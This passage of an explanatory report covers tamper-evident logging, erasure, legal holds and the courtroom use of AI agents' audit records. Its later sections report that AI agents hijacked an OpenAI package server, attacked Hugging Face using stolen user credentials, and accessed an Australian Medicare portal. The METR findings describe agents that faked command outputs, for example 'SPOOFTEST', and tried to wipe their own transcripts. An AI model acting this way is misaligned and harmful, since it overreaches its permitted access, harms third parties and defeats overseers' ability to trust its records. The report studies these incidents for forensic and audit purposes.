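The simplest solution for a single entry is to keep only a hash of the details in the chain and store the details elsewhere, as the firm does in the tamper-evident example for G-204. *Mandato* treats sensitive arguments this way, so that the operator can disclose them later without storing personal data in bulk in the log. *Federated Sovereign Transport Protocol (FSTP)* (2026), a design for organisations that want to coordinate without disclosing their data, does the same and calls what remains after deletion a "dangling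 pointer". The chain stays valid because it still contains the hash of the deleted details.

Someone may be able to guess the details behind a plain hash, so the harness should add a long random number to the details before hashing them. If the firm deletes the number along with the details, nobody can test a guess against the hash.

### How aiAuthZ redacts an entry

Kodathala (2026), in *aiAuthZ*, describes a gateway that checks an agent's tool calls against a policy before they run. It runs on a separate machine, for which the agent has no credentials. The gateway also keeps a hash-chained log from which it can remove old details. If the firm used it for the €760 payment, it would work as follows:

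1. The gateway decides whether to allow the call. It encrypts the arguments and result with a master key and stores them, and it adds a row for the decision to the log.
2. It calculates the row's hash from the previous row's hash, the row's number, and fields such as the decision and a hash of the content. The encrypted text isn't part of this calculation.
3. When the retention period ends, a redaction program empties the encrypted fields and marks the row as redacted. It doesn't delete the row.
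4. The gateway adds a new entry to the chain to record the redaction.
5. An auditor recomputes the chain. Every link is still valid, because the program changed nothing that the hashes cover.

The auditor can then confirm that the gateway allowed a payment call at 11:37 on 4 March, but can no longer read whom the agent paid or how much.

Kodathala calls this "crypto-erasure", a term that usually means destroying an encryption key. The redaction program doesn't destroy a key, and couldn't do so for a single payment because the same master key encrypts everything. A backup made before the redaction would therefore still contain the contractor's details, and anyone with the backup and the master key could read them. The details become unrecoverable, as Kodathala claims, only if the firm also deletes its backups. The software's 58 tests include crypto-erasure and all pass, but they would not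 find a forgotten copy on another disk.

The design's second weakness is that an administrator could empty the encrypted fields for April's €12,400 payment years too early. The missing details would be obvious, but the chain would still verify because emptying those fields doesn't break it. An auditor should match every empty field to a redaction entry and check that the row was old enough to redact at the time.

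### Destroying a key

The harness encrypts each payment's details with a separate random key and stores the keys in another system. To erase the contractor's details, the firm destroys her key, which makes every encrypted copy unreadable, including those in backups and in locked write-once storage. The keys don't belong in write-once storage, because the firm must be able to destroy every copy of them.

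The keys also have to be independent of each other. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, a program calculates a key for each group of events from a master secret, and a key for each event from the group's key:

```
group key = HKDF(master secret, group number)
event key = HKDF(group key, event number)
```

HKDF is a standard function for deriving keys, and it always produces the same key from the same inputs. Deleting the contractor's event key therefore achieves nothing, because anyone with the group key can calculate it again. The paper points this out and requires the operator to destroy or re-encrypt the group's key material. But anyone with the master secret can recalculate the group key in the same way, so the operator would have to destroy the master secret too. It would then lose access to every other payment unless it had first encrypted those under new keys. Independent random keys avoid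 the problem but give the firm more keys to manage.

Ordinary deletion can also leave data behind. Many agents search a *vector database*, which stores texts as lists of numbers so that software can find passages with similar meanings. *Ghost Vectors* (2026) reports that entries marked as deleted in such a database can still be reconstructed from its storage. A firm that redacts the contractor from its log may therefore still have her details in the documents its agent searches. The paper proposes changing encryption keys regularly, destroying the old ones and issuing a signed proof of each destruction.

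### Is that legally enough?

Researchers disagree about how far these methods satisfy the right to erasure. *Ghost Vectors* claims that a signed proof of key destruction meets the GDPR's requirement for demonstrable erasure. Kodathala writes that erasure and an unbroken audit history can coexist. *Federated Sovereign Transport Protocol (FSTP)* claims that its solution applies under any legal framework, but later leaves compliance with Article 17 to a separate legal analysis in each jurisdiction. *Agent Flight Recorder* does not claim that its method is legally sufficient, because that depends on the jurisdiction, the retention policy and whether the remaining metadata can be linked to a person.

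The cautious position is better. After redaction, the firm's entry for the contractor might still contain the time, the accounts manager's staff number and the gateway reference G-203. While the gateway's log exists, anyone with access to both files can look up G-203 and find the contractor's bank account. The staff number also identifies the manager, who has her own data protection rights. The hash could also link the entry to the contractor if the harness didn't add a random number.

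The signed proof can show that a particular system reported destroying a key, but not that nobody had copied the key beforehand. The firm should therefore ask a data protection lawyer about the fields that remain as well as the encryption.

### Legal holds

A *legal hold* requires a firm to suspend its normal deletion schedule for records that may be relevant to a lawsuit or investigation. In May 2025, for example, a US court hearing the *New York Times*' copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including some that users had asked it to delete.

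When the machine-parts maker disputes the €12,400 payment, the firm should place a hold on every record it may need, including the application log, the approval, the grant, the gateway's log and any copy at the model provider. The hold should also cover the keys and checkpoints, because an encrypted file becomes unreadable if another program destroys its key on schedule. A redaction program that selects rows only by age, like the one Kodathala describes, would need an exception for records on hold.

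A legal hold can't restore records that have already been deleted. If the automation team deletes its application log entries after 30 days, it had deleted those from March by the end of April, long before the dispute. In many legal systems, firms may have to preserve evidence as soon as they can reasonably expect a dispute, so an angry letter from the parts maker in late March might have been reason enough to save the log.

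The hold should also be no wider than necessary. A lawsuit by the parts maker gives the firm little reason to keep the cleaning contractor's details longer. When the dispute ends, somebody has to release the hold, or the records will remain indefinitely.

### Showing that deletion followed the schedule

An auditor who finds no application log for March needs to know whether the firm deleted it routinely or to hide something. The firm can answer with a written deletion schedule that predates any dispute and a *deletion record* for each run of the deletion program. The record should include the time, the version of the schedule, the range and number of entries deleted, the program or person responsible, and any entries that the program skipped because of a hold. The firm can add this record to the hash chain like any other entry and give the checkpoint to a witness.

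To find records that the firm kept too long, the auditor then picks a payment whose retention period has ended and searches for its details in the live database, the backups and the copies at other companies. To find records that the firm deleted too early, the auditor compares the firm's entries with the gateway's log and checks that the details of each remaining entry are still readable. Every missing entry or detail should match a deletion record, and nothing should have been deleted while under a hold.

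The deletion record must not repeat the details the firm has erased, such as the contractor's name. "Entry 3, details deleted under schedule version 4" is enough for the auditor.

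## Using the records in an incident investigation or in court

Investigators start with an unexpected event, such as the €8,600 payment to the office-equipment dealer. Unlike auditors, who test a claim worded in advance, they don't know at first which records will matter.

### One timeline from three records

Suppose the treasury team notices on 5 March that G-205 has no entry in the agent's record. The application log is only a day old, so the investigators can still read all of it. It shows an error at 16:48:03 and a harness restart at 16:49:10. A crash between the payment and the write would explain the missing entry.

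The crash would not explain why the agent paid the dealer, so the investigators check the audit trail, including the authorization server's log of grants. If that log is complete and has no grant for the dealer, the payment was unauthorized whether or not the harness crashed.

The automation team might rather report a crash than a deleted entry, and it could have added both lines to the application log afterwards. The investigators therefore look for the restart in a record that the team cannot edit, such as the gateway's log, which should show the harness's connection dropping and returning at about the same time. Investigators rarely have time to check every line this way, so they concentrate on points that somebody disputes or has a reason to falsify.

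### Copying and chain of custody

Investigators work on copies, because a system that is still running may overwrite its old log entries. They hash each file as soon as they have copied it, and start a *chain of custody*, an account of who held each copy and when. For the machine-parts maker's dispute over the €12,400, it might look like this:

| Date | Event | Holder afterwards | Hash of the file |
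|---|---|---|---|
| 12 November, 10:05 | IT security exports the March record while an outside investigator watches | Investigator | 9d41 |
| 12 November, 15:30 | Investigator delivers the drive to the firm's lawyers | Lawyers | 9d41 |
| 19 November | Investigator makes a working copy | Lawyers (original), investigator (copy) | 9d41 for both |
| 3 December | Parts maker's expert receives a copy | Expert | 9d41 |

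If the lawyers can't account for the drive for two days, the matching hash on 19 November is good evidence that nobody changed the file in the meantime. This works only if someone without access to the drive kept the hash, because a person with access to both the drive and the custody form could replace the file and write down a new hash.

The hash from 12 November covers only the period since the export. The investigator needs the witness's checkpoint from 4 March to cover the eight months before the export.

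Stopping an incident can destroy evidence of it, so investigators should copy a system before anyone repairs it. On 5 July 2026, OpenAI found that agents had taken control of an internal server for software packages. It took the server offline and preserved its storage before bringing up a rebuilt server. Its responders recognized the significance of the agents' messages to one another only after the attack on Hugging Face.

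### Who held the records of the Hugging Face intrusion

No single party had a full record of that attack, which reached its height between 11 and 13 July.

| Record | Who had it | What it could show | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' transcripts | OpenAI | Commands, results and the models' reasoning | Parts were missing, and some results were false |
| Messages between agents | OpenAI, on its package server | How the agents shared work | The agents also used other channels |
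| Logs on an outside code sandbox | Hugging Face recovered them | Actions that the agents launched from there | Only what Hugging Face could recover |
| Platform logs | Hugging Face | Activity on its own servers | They did not at first reveal whose agents these were |
| Files in an outside storage account | A third company hosted them, and OpenAI preserved copies | Credentials and data that the agents had stored | Only what the agents put there |

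When Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* on 16 July 2026, it could describe the attack but not name the model behind it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among the files from the outside storage account. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials. In its own investigation, it had also found the same storage account and the name of OpenAI's package server.

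These matches, which came from ordinary logs and files, connected the two investigations. The evidence was persuasive because two companies had collected it separately. The gateway's log supports the agent's record in much the same way.

Account names were less helpful. Many of OpenAI's test runs shared one credential for the package server, so investigators could not identify the agent from an entry that recorded only that credential. On Hugging Face's side, the agents used real users' credentials, so an investigator who treated the account name as proof of who acted would have blamed those users.

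### Where the figure of 17,600 comes from

Reports of the incident often mention about 17,600 actions. Hugging Face first counted "more than 17,000 recorded events". Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's later timeline, which gives about 17,600 actions in about 6,280 clusters, from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July. The daily counts in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* agree with that total:

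```
3,779 + 1,135 + 7,677 + 3,892 + 1,130 = 17,613
```

The figure of 17,613 is therefore a sound count of the actions Hugging Face recovered, but nobody has established how many the agents took. Not all of the recovered actions took place on Hugging Face's servers. The count includes 4,914 from 9 and 10 July, before the first confirmed disclosure of data from a Hugging Face production server, which OpenAI dates to 11 July.

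Hugging Face reconstructed the actions from the logs on the outside sandbox and compared them with its own platform logs. In OpenAI's timeline, the agents first ran code in what appears to be the same sandbox at 08:30 UTC on 9 July, six hours after Hugging Face's count begins. The companies may have counted different things, since Hugging Face included submissions to an evaluation as well as commands. Investigators should check what each party meant by an action before treating such a gap as a sign of tampering.

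Hugging Face used AI agents to read 17,000 events in hours, which would have taken days by hand. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the material because it contained real attack commands. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own servers, so the analysis didn't send the evidence or the stolen credentials outside the company.

The material was also confusing. According to SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, the events included long passages of agents talking to themselves and test code that looked like *rootkits*, programs that hide an intruder. The records were genuine, but an investigator who took them at face value could have wrongly concluded that an attack had taken place.

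### What was missing and what was false

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two staff members to OpenAI's offices for a total of six days, along with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts and a dump of about 1.2 million entries from the agents' main message board. The board held more than 70,000 messages and files from the period under investigation.

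Three people could not read all this, so they relied heavily on AI models, which they describe as often unreliable. They estimate that they used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free. The results varied with how they defined the question. Under a narrow definition, at least 20% of the agents had a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, while earlier and looser definitions gave about 50%.

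OpenAI supplied the data and could redact non-public information from the published findings. METR reports that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions. The first sets of transcripts were incomplete, and OpenAI provided a much fuller set after METR pointed this out. METR then verified that the data contained the vast majority of the relevant activity, but a small fraction was still missing, and many transcripts lacked short passages.

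Some passages were missing because the agents' computing environments sometimes reset, wiping the latest part of the transcript. Some agents tried to trigger a reset on purpose. METR found no sign that they had succeeded by 13 July, but acknowledges that a successful attempt might have left no trace in the transcript. Messages agents had already posted to the board would have survived a reset, so investigators could use them to look for gaps.

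In at least 96 other transcripts, about 7%, METR found clear evidence that agents had replaced the result of a command with a false one. In one case, a command that should print "REAL" is followed by the result "SPOOFTEST". METR saw only small tests of this kind but could not rule out subtler ones.

This appears to conflict with OpenAI's statement that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors saw. OpenAI may have meant different logs, or only that no agent had rewritten a stored entry. METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publication and did not set out to check it, so the apparent conflict remains unresolved.

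Brömme suggests that outside fingerprints could have made it harder to rewrite the history of this incident, but only for records anchored before anyone tampered with them. With "SPOOFTEST", the false result arrived before the system wrote the entry, so a fingerprint would have preserved the false result.

### When discovery comes late

Hugging Face and OpenAI were investigating within days. In another case, OpenAI's agents accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026. OpenAI did not discover the access until August, and the Australian government received notice in September.

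The access happened in June and OpenAI discovered it in August, between 32 and 91 days later. For the government, the gap was between 63 and 121 days. The table applies some common retention periods to these dates. They are for comparison and are not the periods that OpenAI or the government actually used.

| Retention period | Record left when OpenAI discovered the access? | Record left when the government received notice? |
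|---|---|---|
| 30 days, common for application logs | No | No |
| 90 days, as in AWS's event history | Yes, unless the gap was the full 91 days | Depends on the exact dates |
| Six months, the AI Act's minimum for high-risk systems | Yes | Yes |
| 12 months, as under PCI DSS | Yes | Yes |

The portal's own log matters most here because a different organisation kept it. The government had no reason to suspend deletion before September unless it had noticed the access itself. An operator that discovers such an access should therefore ask the other organisation that same day to preserve its logs, even if the operator does not yet understand what happened.

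By the same reasoning, 90 days is too short for an agent that can reach other organisations' systems. A year would have covered this case comfortably.

### Three questions about a record in court

Lawyers sometimes ask whether a log is "reliable", which mixes up three questions. In the dispute over the €12,400, they need separate answers.

| Question | For the entry about the €12,400 | What a matching hash contributes |
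|---|---|---|
| Is this the record it claims to be? | Is this the entry that the harness wrote on 4 March? | Strong evidence, if the reference value dates from March |
| Did a reliable process produce it? | Does the harness record amounts correctly, and was it working that day? | Almost nothing |
| Is its content true? | Did €12,400 reach the parts maker, with the manager's approval? | It makes a later edit an unlikely source of error |

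An entry can pass the first two tests and still be wrong, for example when the bank rejects a payment that the gateway had accepted. The bank statement and the manager's testimony are far better evidence than any hash that the content is true.

### What US federal courts require

If the parts maker sues the firm in a US federal court, the judge decides whether the jury may consider a record (its *admissibility*), and the jury then decides how much to believe it (its *weight*). Several of the Federal Rules of Evidence apply to logs.

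| Rule | What it allows | Possible use for the agent's record |
|---|---|---|
| 803(6) | Business records, as an exception to the ban on hearsay | The manager's approval, which she entered at the time as part of her routine work |
| 901(b)(9) | Authentication by describing a process or system and showing that its result is accurate | An engineer explains how the harness writes its entries |
| 902(13) | The same kind of proof through a qualified person's written certification | The engineer signs a certificate and need not testify on this point |
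| 902(14) | Certification that data copied from a device or file are authentic, by "a process of digital identification" | The investigator certifies that the hashes of the original and the copy match |

*Hearsay* is a person's out-of-court statement that a party offers to prove what the statement asserts. Rule 803(6) makes an exception for a business record if someone with knowledge made it or supplied its information at or near the time of the event, and if the business regularly keeps such records. The other side can still block the record by showing that its source or preparation makes it untrustworthy. Evidence that the agent could edit its own log would support that argument.

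Several US courts have held that entries a machine generates by itself are not hearsay, because no person made a statement. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), a federal appeals court applied this reasoning to a map marker and coordinates that Google Earth had generated automatically. The gateway's log of the payment would probably not be hearsay either. The model's written reasoning is harder to classify, because it reads like a person's statement although no person made it.

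A certificate under rule 902(13) or 902(14) settles only authenticity. The parts maker can accept that the file is a perfect copy and still argue that its contents are hearsay or false. The firm must also give notice before the trial, so the parts maker has a fair chance to challenge the certificate.

None of these rules requires a hash chain, a signature or an outside checkpoint. To authenticate a record, a party usually needs only enough evidence for a jury to find that the record is what the party claims. An engineer's explanation can be enough, and judges generally treat a bare possibility of tampering as affecting the record's weight, not its admissibility. The hearsay rule usually doesn't exclude the firm's own statements when the parts maker offers them against the firm. *Mandato* therefore goes too far in calling ordinary application logs "nearly worthless in a dispute". Tamper evidence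 is most useful when the other side has a specific reason to suspect a change.

Under rule 803(7), a party can use the absence of an entry from a regularly kept business record as evidence that an event did not happen. The firm might argue that the agent never paid the dealer because the G-205 record has no such payment. The dealer's lawyers could respond by pointing to the crash at 16:48, or to any other evidence that the harness sometimes left payments out of the record.

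### Evidence that an AI model has analysed

A log entry differs from a conclusion that software draws from many entries. METR's figure of about 7% came from a model that searched the transcripts for signs of tampering, and METR knows that the model missed some cases, including one by the agent that had started the message board. If a human expert gave such a figure in court, Rule 702 would require the expert to have based it on sufficient facts and to have reliably applied a reliable method.

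Proposed rule 707 would apply the same requirements when a party offers machine-generated evidence of this kind without an expert witness. It would exempt simple scientific instruments. The rule probably wouldn't cover an entry recording that the gateway accepted €12,400, since that involves no expert judgement, but it could easily cover a model's finding that the agent had acted without authority.

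The federal judiciary published the proposal in August 2025, and public comment closed in February 2026. As of October 2026, it is not in force. The remaining steps include approval by the Supreme Court and a period for Congress to object, so it could not take effect before 1 December 2027. The judiciary may still change or drop it. For now, a party that wants to use an AI model's analysis is safest with an expert who can explain the method and has checked a sample against the original logs.

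### The EU's presumptions for timestamps and seals

EU law can make part of the proof easier. The eIDAS regulation, which covers electronic identification and trust services, creates legal presumptions for timestamps and seals from providers that national authorities have approved as *qualified*. A court must presume that the date and time on a qualified timestamp are accurate and that the data attached to it are intact. For a *qualified seal*, which works like an organisation's signature, the court must presume that the data are intact and come from the organisation named in the seal. The other side can try to disprove either presumption.

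If the firm had obtained a qualified timestamp for its final hash at 18:00 on 4 March, the parts maker would have to show that the time was wrong or the hash had changed. The presumption covers only the data that the provider stamped, which here is the hash e6b8. The firm would still have to show that its file produces that hash, which anyone can check by repeating the calculation. Neither instrument creates a presumption that the firm paid €12,400 or that there were only four payments.

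An ordinary timestamp carries no such presumption, but a court cannot reject it solely because it is electronic or not qualified. The regulation gives electronic documents similar protection, so the firm could also offer its plain application log in an EU court, which would assess it under national rules of evidence.

*Mandato* proposes using these instruments for agents' records. The person who delegates a task would sign the agent's permission with a qualified certificate, or an organisation would use its seal. A provider would then seal and timestamp regular checkpoints of the log. A later service would issue extracts as sealed evidence packages for audits and court cases. The first two steps need only services that companies can already buy, but the evidence service was still under discussion with a possible partner, and the paper reports no test results.

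The proposal also claims that an outsider could verify the log's completeness without trusting the operator, because every tool call must pass through Mandato's program. This would be true only if the agent had no other way to call tools and the program recorded every call. According to the paper itself, an operator could suppress an entry before the next checkpoint. A qualified timestamp would then give the shortened log the same legal presumption as a complete one.
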